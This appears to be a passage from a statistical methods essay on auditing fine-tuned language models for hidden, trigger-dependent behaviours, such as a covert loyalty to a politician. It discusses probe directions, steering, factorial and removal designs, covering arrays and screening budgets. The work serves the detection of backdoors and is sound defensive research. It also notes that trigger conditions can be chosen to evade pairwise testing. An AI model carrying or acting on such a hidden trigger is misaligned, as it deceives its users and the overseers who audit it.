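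A correlation over four models can easily arise by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts into halves and calculated the slope for each pair of framings in each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. This suggests the slopes are mostly reproducible for these four models, but four models are too few to establish a trend for models in general. Two other model families, one with six sizes and one with four, also had both positive and negative correlations.

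The directions depended on the wording. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the task text, their cosine similarity was 0.9995. With different pairs of framings, it was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was shared by all the framings, while 40 per cent was specific to the evaluation framing and 32 per cent to the deployment framing.

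Noël also tested whether the 400 labelled prompts could support the usual interpretation. A classifier that counted words, without using a language model, separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. With shuffled labels it scored 0.515. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "write" distinguished the two kinds. Any direction that tracks the format of a prompt will score well on this set. When Noël shuffled the labels used to build one published study's directions, the new directions still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores.

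### Why more items do not help

Noël then used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in a score among the choices that produced it. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. The interaction between wording and model was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between test items and model.

These variances determine how reliably the score can rank models:

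reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(wording × model)/k + V(item × model)/n + V(residual)/(k × n)].

Here V is variance, k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of blocks of test items (Noël divided the 400 items into four). A reliability of 1 means new wordings and new items would leave the differences between models unchanged, while a reliability near 0 means the observed differences give almost no information about the models.

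Wording distorts the comparison only when it raises some models' scores more than others', so the formula leaves out the main effect of wording, which shifts every model's score equally. Adding items reduces only the terms divided by n. It does not reduce the wording-by-model term, because every item uses the same wording.

If we set the variance between models to 1, Noël's results correspond to about 46 for the wording-by-model term and 3.4 for the item-by-model term. With one wording and unlimited items, the reliability is 1/(1 + 46) = 0.02. With unlimited wordings and the original four blocks of items, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54. Researchers often aim for 0.80, so these four models may be too similar to rank well.

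The size of the problem varies between model families. In the OLMo-2 family, the models accounted for 13 per cent of the variance, and the wording-by-model term was only about twice as large as the item-by-model term. Noël also designed the 36 pairs to be varied, and more similar framings would probably have produced less variation. But in all three families, the wording-by-model term was larger than both the model's own share and the item-by-model term.

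Details that researchers often leave unreported mattered even more. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit one published description. They differed in choices such as which layers to include and how to treat blank tokens. When Noël added the version as another factor, it accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, the largest single share. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a reference should therefore run the same code on both.

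### One wording per cell

Suppose an auditor writes one extreme request and one ordinary request, and inserts each politician's name into both. Within each request, the surrounding text is the same for both politicians, so whatever it adds to both readouts cancels when the auditor swaps the actor. Changing the intent, however, requires changing the words. With only one wording for each intent, the effect of intent is therefore aliased with the effect of the wording. The interaction between actor and intent is aliased too, because one request may draw more attention to the name than the other for reasons unrelated to how extreme it is.

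Even the effect of actor is partly an effect of wording, because one politician's name may be longer than another's, more common in the training data, or also the name of a place. An auditor can test this by sometimes identifying the politician by office or biography instead of by name.

We can calculate how much the wording adds to the error. Suppose the effect of swapping the politician varies between different phrasings of the same intent, with a standard deviation of 2. Readouts within a cell have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, and the auditor runs 100 prompts per cell that differ in everything except the phrasing of the request. Without the conventional factor of one half, the interaction has a variance of

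4 × 25/100 + 2 × 4 = 1 + 8 = 9,

where the first term comes from the prompts and the second from the two phrasings. The standard error is 3. Running 10,000 prompts per cell reduces it only to 2.8. Spreading the original 100 prompts over eight phrasings of each intent reduces the second term to 1 and the standard error to 1.4.

A standard error calculated only from the spread of the 100 prompts would be 1, because the prompts contain no information about phrasings the auditor never tried. Noël traces the criticism of this mistake to a 1973 paper in which the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing a sample of words and treating the results as if they applied to the whole language.

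Many auditors already vary their prompts, which helps if they also vary the words that express the condition. Noël examined prompts from one of the published studies, whose items differed in surface form. A direction built from a single item had a cosine of 0.14 with the direction from the full set, compared with 0.99 for Noël's own items, which kept the framing fixed. Adding items as varied as the published study's also adds wordings of the condition, whereas a hundred prompts from one template contain only one wording.

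Careful matching does not solve this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. It argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes several aliases, but in Noël's experiment the directions differed by 68 degrees even though the task text was identical. The 16 pairs protect against this effect only to the extent that the wording of each condition varies across pairs.

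### Setting a factor inside the model

An auditor with access to activations can also set a factor without writing it into the prompt. Cyberey and colleagues did this to test language models for gender and racial bias in simulated criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. They removed explicit statements of gender or race from the prompts, or set them to a neutral value. Then, at one layer, they replaced the activation's component along a gender or race direction with a chosen amount, from −1 to +1. They measured the model's sensitivity to gender or race as the slope of its output against this amount.

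They compared this method with two ways of conveying race in the text of the criminal trial task. In one, the defendant's statement was in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. In the other, the prompt stated the speaker's race. For steering, they used directions from two datasets, one of dialects and one of texts by people writing as members of different racial groups. The numbers in the table are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more convictions for Black speakers.

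| Model | Dialect in the text | Race stated in the text | Steering, dialect data | Steering, identity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B, a legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The two text methods give different effect sizes in every model, and different signs in the legal model. The two steering directions give the same sign in every model, but different effect sizes in the legal model, where they came from different layers. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is more robust and can reveal bias that text-based tests miss.

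The sizes in the text and steering columns are not directly comparable, because the text columns give the difference between two groups of prompts, while the steering columns give the change for one unit on a scale from −1 to +1. A score of 19.7 also depends on how Cyberey and colleagues defined that unit, which they based on the spread of activations in a separate set of texts.

The paper's best evidence that steering measures something real comes from credit scoring. Stating the applicant's gender changed Llama's predictions of bad credit by only 0.7 points, while steering gave a score of 5.1, with men rated the worse risks. When the prompt instead used first names given almost exclusively to one sex, the difference was 4.3 points in the same direction, and it shrank when less distinctive names were included. The finance model showed the opposite bias when the prompt stated the gender,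 but its bias with names agreed with the steering result.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the influence of the other variables in the credit applications, such as credit history or savings. They measured the share of the variance in the model's predictions due to each variable alone. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This suggests that steering barely changed the main effects. These shares don't include interactions, though, so an auditor looking for an interaction would need a further check.

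### What steering adds to the comparison

Steering means the prompt doesn't have to express the factor in words, but the steering direction still comes from text. Cyberey and colleagues' two gender directions had cosines of 0.86 to 0.97, and their two race directions had cosines of 0.68 to 0.84 in the three models where both came from the same layer. This is much closer agreement than Noël found between framings. Still, each direction may include other differences between the texts it came from, such as informality in the case of dialect, so the wording of those texts becomes an alias of the steered factor.

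A steering vector can also change several behaviours at once. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or concision, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. An auditor who steers towards extreme intent might therefore also make the answers longer or more cautious, and attribute the result to intent.

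Checking that two directions are nearly perpendicular does not rule this out. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these side effects. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Measures of similarity between two directions cannot predict this difference, because they give the same value in either order.

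The steered level may also differ from anything a prompt would produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activation in one model and 26 times in the other. At the natural length they had little effect. Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, chosen because steering worked well there. Cyberey and colleagues scaled their vectors to the model's natural range, which should reduce this problem.

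The average effect of steering can hide opposite effects on different prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which steering vectors made with the standard method pushed behaviour in the wrong direction on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. In factorial terms, the steered factor interacts strongly with the prompt, so its average effect depends on which prompts the auditor includes.

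Steering can also miss a hidden trigger, because steering at one layer affects only the layers after it. If fine-tuning taught the model to recognise the politician's name in an earlier layer, adding a "politician" direction later might not set off the behaviour, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the politician does not matter. The auditor can test for this by also running prompts that name the politician, and treating the method of setting the actor (steering or prompt) as another factor. If the actor's effect differs between the two methods, the auditor should report both values, since their average could be close to zero even when each is large, as would happen with the legal model in the trial task.

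## The smallest designs that separate the behaviour

After choosing comparison levels and wordings, an auditor has to decide which cells to run and how many prompts to put in each. Leaving out cells saves work, but it always requires an assumption about effects that the auditor then can't measure.

### Sixteen cells with no assumptions

The three-way interaction gives a non-zero weight to all eight prompt cells, so an auditor who assumes nothing has to run all of them. In baseline coding, the interaction is

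d = y(all on) − S + T − y(all off),

where y is a cell's average readout, S is the sum of the three cells with one condition removed, and T is the sum of the three cells with only one condition present. Comparing d with its value in a reference model takes 16 cells.

If the cell averages have independent errors of the same size, d has 8 times the variance of one cell average, and the difference between two models has 16 times.

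### Five cells per model

The auditor can run fewer cells by assuming that the conditions have no two-way interactions, meaning that the effects of any two conditions add when the third is off. This assumption has to be made in baseline coding, because in ±1 coding the hidden behaviour itself contributes to every two-way interaction.

Let b be the readout with every condition off, and let p, r and s be the amounts that the politician, the request and the situation each add. Five well-chosen cells can determine these four unknowns and d. In the removal design, the auditor starts from the full trigger and removes each condition once.

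| Cell | Readout |
|---|---|
| All on | b + p + r + s + d |
| Politician removed | b + r + s |
| Request removed | b + p + s |
| Situation removed | b + p + r |
| All off | b |

The three middle cells add up to S = 3b + 2(p + r + s). Subtracting half of this from the all-on cell cancels p, r and s and leaves d − b/2. Adding half of the all-off cell then gives

d = y(all on) − S/2 + y(all off)/2.

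The variance is the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 3 × ¼ + ¼ = 2.

The formula compares the sum of the drops from removing each condition separately with the drop from removing all three. If the effects were additive, the two would be equal. A behaviour that needs all three conditions disappears whenever one is removed, so its contribution, d, appears three times in the sum but only once in the total drop, an excess of 2d. In the earlier invented example, the politician added 1, the request 3, the situation 2 and the hidden behaviour 8. The all-on cell was therefore 14, and the cells with one condition removed were 5, 3 and 4. The separate drops are 9, 11 and 10, which add up to 30. The total drop is 14, so d is half the difference, or 8.

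In the addition design, the auditor starts from the all-off cell, adds each condition once, and also runs the full trigger. Here T = 3b + p + r + s, so

d = y(all on) − T + 2y(all off).

The addition design has a variance of 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and half of that comes from the all-off cell, which has a weight of 2. The design uses as many cells as the removal design and makes the same assumption, but needs four times as many prompts for the same precision.

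The two designs also differ in their error when pairs of conditions interact. Each two-way interaction appears once in the all-on cell, once in S (because one of the three removals leaves that pair in place) and never in T. The removal design therefore adds half the sum of the two-way interactions to its estimate of d, and the addition design adds the whole sum. Suppose an extreme request about the target politician adds a further 2 in any situation. The all-on cell becomes 16 and the cell without the situation becomes 6. The removal design gives 16 − (5 + 3 + 6)/2 = 9, the addition design gives 16 − 6 = 10, and all eight cells together give the correct value of 8.

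The assumption is easier to satisfy with a reference model. Two-way interactions that are the same in both models cancel when the auditor subtracts one model's results from the other's, so the estimate is wrong only to the extent that fine-tuning changed them. This is still a risk, because fine-tuning may have installed a behaviour that needs only two of the conditions.

Four cells per model are enough if the auditor wants only d and not the separate effects of the conditions. The auditor treats the politician and the request as a single factor, either both on or both off, and crosses it with the situation:

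d = y(all on) − y(situation removed) − y(situation alone) + y(all off).

This design has a variance of 4. It allows the politician and the request to interact, but assumes that neither interacts with the situation by itself. It uses fewer cells than the removal design but needs more prompts in total.

### Designs for more conditions

For k conditions, the removal design divides both S and the all-off cell by k − 1, so its variance is 1 + (k + 1)/(k − 1)². The addition design multiplies the all-off cell by k − 1, so its variance is 1 + k + (k − 1)². With five conditions, the variance is about 1.4 for the removal design and 22 for the addition design.

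Woods and Lewis describe a design that tests all conditions off, each condition on by itself, each condition off by itself, and all conditions on. With three conditions this is the full set of eight cells, but with ten it takes 22 cells instead of 1,024. It gives two simple effects for each condition, one with all the others off and one with all the others on. The method ranks conditions by the larger of the two effects, so each condition that a hidden behaviour of size d depends on scores about d, however many such conditions there are. But if one of the ten conditions suppresses the behaviour, it will not appear in the all-on cell, and the conditions it depends on may all score zero.

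### A three-way interaction made of pairs

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* calls the addition design's five-cell formula a three-way interaction. The study tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the eight combinations that constrained format, persona and urgency at the same time averaged 7.6 percentage points below the additive prediction.

We can calculate the actual three-way interaction, averaged over these eight combinations, from the published tables. We can work out the pass rate for each constraint alone from the additive predictions they list. The tables also give the average pass rate at each level of each factor, which then determines the averages for pairs of constraints. The results for GPT-4o-mini are as follows.

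| Constraints in the prompt | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8 |
| Format | 80.2 |
| Persona | 70.7 |
| Urgency | 82.6 |
| Format and persona | 78.4 |
| Format and urgency | 79.0 |
| Persona and urgency | 80.6 |
| All three | 78.4 |

Before rounding, the addition design gives −7.6, the removal design gives −3.8, and all eight cells give +0.1. The average three-way interaction is therefore close to zero, and the reported −7.6 comes from pairwise interactions, mostly between format and urgency. Separately, these two raise the pass rate by 6.4 and 8.8 points, but together they raise it by only about 5, 10 points less than the sum. The same calculation for GPT-4o changes the reported −4.2 to +1.2.

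The study's practical conclusion still holds, because testing constraints one at a time overestimates how well these two models handle them together. But a developer trying to fix the problem would look at format and urgency rather than a special effect of combining all three.

The same unconstrained baseline, the all-off cell, enters all eight estimates for a model with a weight of 2. If its pass rate were 3 points too low by chance, all eight interactions would be 6 points too negative. The finding that all eight are negative for GPT-4o-mini is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent negative results would be.

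### How many prompts

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a hidden behaviour that raises the readout by one standard deviation, measured across prompts within a cell. A test at the 5 per cent two-sided level has 80 per cent power if the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n independent prompts in each cell, this requires

n = 2.80² × (sum of squared weights) = 7.85 × (sum of squared weights).

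The table applies this to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its reference.

| Design | Cells in both models | Sum of squared weights | Prompts per cell | Total | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 16 | 16 | 126 | 2,016 | none |
| Removal | 10 | 4 | 32 | 320 | half the change in the two-way interactions |
| Addition | 10 | 16 | 126 | 1,260 | all of that change |
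| Four cells per model | 8 | 8 | 63 | 504 | the change in the two that involve the situation |

An effect half as large needs four times as many prompts. In the removal design, the auditor can use about 10 per cent fewer prompts by putting 48 in each all-on cell and 24 in each of the others, because the all-on cell has twice the weight. These numbers don't allow for differences between training runs.

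The auditor can also use fewer prompts by pairing them, which means writing one scenario and editing it to fit every cell. Anything the scenario adds equally to all its versions then cancels in the contrast. If the readouts of any two versions have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of a contrast by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the full design needs 63 scenarios instead of 126 separate prompts per cell, and the removal design needs 16 instead of 32. The auditor calculates the contrast within each scenario and estimates the standard error from the spread of these values.

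*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested every condition on the same 164 problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 82.9 per cent of them with extreme urgency alone and 73.2 per cent with JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The published odds ratio of 3.67 implies that 22 problems went from pass to fail and 6 went from fail to pass. Independent results with these pass rates would differ on about 57 problems instead of 28, so using the same problems roughly halved the variance of this comparison. If the other conditions are similarly correlated, the study's largest interaction, −12.2 points for the same three constraints, has a standard error of about 6 points. Because it is the largest of many estimates, it probably overstates the true value.

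Using several wordings has the opposite effect on the number of prompts, because the estimate of d varies with the wording. Suppose each set of templates, with one template per cell, has its own value of the contrast, and the standard deviation of these values is half the standard deviation across prompts. Taking the variance across prompts as 1, the test above can tolerate a total variance of 1/7.85 = 0.127. A single set of templates contributes 0.25, so no number of prompts is enough. Averaging over four sets reduces this to 0.0625, and the full design then needs 247 prompts per cell. With eight sets, it needs 167.

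### Covering and locating combinations

These designs assume that the auditor already has a politician, a kind of request and a situation in mind. Often the auditor has only a long list of features that might matter. Software testers have the same problem with programs that fail only under certain combinations of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, build their method on the observation that most faults involve only a few settings. (Testers call any combination of settings an interaction, even if its effects are additive.)

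*Coverage, Location, Detection, and Measurement*, a Fields Institute talk abstract, distinguishes three tasks: finding out whether any combination matters, finding out which one does, and measuring how much each one matters. It assigns measurement to the statistical design of experiments, which includes the factorial designs above. The other two tasks need far fewer tests.

A covering array of strength 2 is a set of tests in which every pair of levels from any two factors occurs at least once. *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a printer that has four settings: portrait or landscape, A4 or A5, colour or not, and double-sided or not. There are 16 combinations, but five tests can cover every pair.

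| Test | Layout | Paper | Colour | Double-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portrait | A4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Portrait | A4 | No | No |
| 3 | Portrait | A5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Landscape | A4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Landscape | A5 | Yes | No |

If a pair of settings always makes the printer fail, at least one test will fail. But suppose only test 3 fails. Three of its six pairs also occur in tests that passed, so they can't be the cause. The other three all involve A5 paper, and the tester cannot tell which of them is responsible.

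A locating array solves this by giving every pair a different pattern of tests. For the printer, it takes seven tests:

| Test | Layout | Paper | Colour | Double-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portrait | A4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Portrait | A4 | No | No |
| 3 | Portrait | A5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Portrait | A5 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Landscape | A4 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Landscape | A5 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Landscape | A5 | No | No |

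If at most one pair causes failures and only tests 4 and 5 fail, the cause must be printing double-sided without colour, because no other pair occurs in exactly those two tests. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors. Konishi and colleagues found an array of 18 tests for 22 two-level factors, which have more than four million combinations.

Language models are less predictable than this printer. Suppose the bad pair causes a failure only 70 per cent of the time, like the behaviour in Lamerton and Roger's models, and test 4 passes but test 5 fails. The only pair unique to test 5 is landscape with A4, so the tester would confidently blame the wrong pair. This would happen in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of attempts. Running each test four times, and counting it as failed if any run fails, reduces the chance of missing the behaviour in a given test from 30 per cent to less than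 1 per cent.

Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, design the array to tolerate such errors. They require every combination to occur in several tests, and any two candidate explanations to differ in several tests, so that one wrong result does not cause one explanation to be mistaken for another. They also show that allowing for two causes takes far more computation, which is why most work assumes a single cause. With 20 factors at three levels each, there are 1,710 possible pairs of levels but 1,461,195 ways to choose two of those pairs. Checking that no two of these choices give the same pattern takes more than a trillion comparisons.

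A hidden behaviour may also depend on more than two conditions. Dougherty and colleagues cite evidence that testing all pairs of settings finds about half of software faults, while testing all combinations of six settings finds over 99 per cent. Unlike a programmer whose code contains a fault, someone who installs a hidden behaviour can choose how many conditions it depends on. The running example has three two-level factors, so covering every three-way combination takes all eight cells.

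### Removing blocks from a system prompt

Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, used both single removals and a covering array to study the system prompt of the coding assistant Claude Code. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Mason divided this one into 56 blocks, 22 of which can be removed without breaking the assistant's tools or security rules, and wrote a test for each of the 22 to measure how well a model follows it.

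Mason first removed each block by itself. With the English prompt, every removal made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well on average. The largest drop among the blocks listed was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a Spanish translation, most removals improved the average. These changes are simple effects, because they were measured with all the other blocks present, although Mason calls them main effects. Testing one more configuration, with all 22 blocks removed, would show whether the separate changes add up to the total change.

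Mason then used a covering array of strength 2 to remove blocks in combination. The average change was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. After Mason rewrote three of the Spanish commands as statements of fact, the Spanish average was −0.055. The rewriting also affected some blocks that Mason had not rewritten, which suggests that the effect of one instruction depends on how others are phrased.

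These averages describe the prompt as a whole. A covering array generally can't estimate each pair's effect separately, since 22 blocks form 231 pairs and as few as eight configurations can cover them all. Mason reports that one block, an instruction not to give time estimates, appears in 15 of the 20 largest interactions in English. That block also has the largest single-removal effect of those listed. If the configurations don't separate the pairs, a large effect from one block can make many of its pairs look important. The 18-test locating array would not resolve this either, because it assumes that only one pair is responsible, while Mason's results suggest that many blocks matter at once.

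The evidence for the difference between languages is also limited. Mason ran each test three times at a setting that makes the model's answers nearly deterministic, so the repeats add little. Mason tried the combined removals on only one model and did not test whether the difference between English and Spanish was larger than chance would produce. All the experiments together cost 69 dollars, so larger versions would be affordable.

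### Long lists of politicians and conditions

Covering arrays work well for many factors with few levels each, but they offer no saving for two factors with many levels. If the auditor has 50 candidate politicians and 20 candidate conditions, and the behaviour appears only for one particular pair, the auditor needs to test all 50 × 20 = 1,000 cells to be sure of including it. Adding a third factor with ten levels need not increase the number of tests if only pairs matter, but a behaviour that requires a particular level of all three factors would take 10,000.

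Lamerton and Roger suggest 20 automated conversations per combination as an example for their proposed sweep, which here would mean 20,000 conversations. The auditor needs fewer to see the behaviour once. If it appears in 70 per cent of suitable conversations, the chance of missing it in three conversations is 2.7 per cent. If it appears in 40 per cent, the chance of missing it in six is about 5 per cent. If it appears in only 3 per cent, the auditor needs about 100 conversations to keep the chance of missing it near 5 per cent. To shorten the list of conditions, Lamerton and Roger suggest grouping those with similar meanings or looking for distinctive patterns in the model's behaviour.

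Experimenters have long saved work by testing factors in groups. Woods and Lewis trace the idea to pooled blood samples, where one negative test clears everyone in the pool. They also describe sequential bifurcation, which first tests with all factors off and with all factors on, then splits the factors into two groups and turns on only the first. If the readout stays at its all-off level, the method discards that group. This works when the factors have separate effects in the same direction. It fails for a hidden behaviour that needs both the politician and the request if they are in different groups. Turning on the first group then does nothing, so the method discards a condition that the behaviour needs.

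An auditor who has already found one prompt that sets off the behaviour can adapt the method. Suppose the prompt has 64 features that the auditor can switch off, and the behaviour needs three of them. The auditor numbers the features and turns on only the first 32, then tries fewer if the behaviour appears and more if it doesn't. Six tests find the highest-numbered feature the behaviour needs. The auditor keeps that feature on and searches the earlier ones in the same way. Finding all three takes about 20 tests, compared with 64 for removing each feature separately. The search works only if each test gives a reliable answer and no feature suppresses the behaviour.

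Politicians are harder to group. An auditor could name five in each prompt and run a fifth as many cells, but a loyalty that depends on whether the user's plans would help one politician may not appear when the plans concern five.

### A worked sequence

Suppose the auditor has the 50 politicians and 20 conditions, each combining a kind of request with a situation. The readout is a projection onto a direction chosen in advance. The auditor can first screen all the candidates using few resources, then find out which parts of the trigger matter for the few that stand out, and run the resource-intensive test last.

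To screen the 1,000 cells, the auditor writes ten prompts for each and runs them through both models, which takes 20,000 readouts. Reading an activation does not require the model to generate a reply, so this takes much less compute than 20,000 conversations. In each cell, the auditor subtracts the reference model's average from the fine-tuned model's. From that difference, the auditor subtracts the average difference for that politician and the average difference for that condition, then adds back the overall average difference. The result is the cell's interaction. If only one cell contains a behaviour, and its size is d, that cell's interaction is d × 49/50 × 19/20 ≈ 0.93d.

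If the two models' readouts for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the difference in each cell has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations. A behaviour of one standard deviation then has about a 90 per cent chance of being among the 50 largest interactions. But the largest of 1,000 harmless cells will typically also be about one standard deviation, or 3.2 standard errors, above zero, so the auditor tests the top 50 again with 40 new prompts each. This takes 4,000 readouts and reduces the standard error to 0.16. A cut-off of half a standard deviation is then about three standard errors from both zero and the true effect, so it removes most cells that ranked highly by chance. Cells with ordinary interactions that fine-tuning changed may remain.

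The screen may still find nothing if the prompts don't trigger the behaviour. Petri's conversations mostly failed to trigger it in Lamerton and Roger's models trained on diluted data.

**Removing one condition at a time.** Suppose the only remaining candidate combines a particular politician, an extreme request and the last week of a campaign. The auditor runs the removal design on both models, with 32 prompts per cell and 320 readouts in total. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average minus the reference model's for two possible sets of results.

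| Cell | Behaviour needs all three conditions | Behaviour needs only the politician and the request |
|---|---|---|
| All on | 9 | 8 |
| Another politician | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary request | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary week | 2 | 8 |
| All off | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate of d | 7 | 3 |

The estimate of 3 in the last column is wrong, because this behaviour does not depend on the week. The 3 is half of the two-way interaction of 6 between the politician and the request. The auditor can see the mistake in the separate cells, where changing the week leaves the readout at 8. Auditors should therefore look at each removal as well as the estimate of d.

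If all three conditions seem to matter, the auditor runs the full design of 16 cells with 126 new prompts in each, or with 63 new scenarios if pairing works as well as in the example above. The prompts should use several new sets of templates, with more prompts if the results vary between sets. If the week made no difference, the auditor can vary it across prompts and cross only politician, request and model. This takes 504 prompts, with 63 in each of eight cells.

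The auditor needs new prompts for the final test, because this candidate was selected partly for its high readouts on the screening prompts. Those readouts were high partly by luck, so reusing the prompts would make the effect look larger than it is. The auditor should also fix the direction, the layer and the contrast before running the new prompts. If three candidates reach this stage, the auditor can divide the 5 per cent error rate equally among them, which raises the number of prompts per cell in the full design from 126 to 168.
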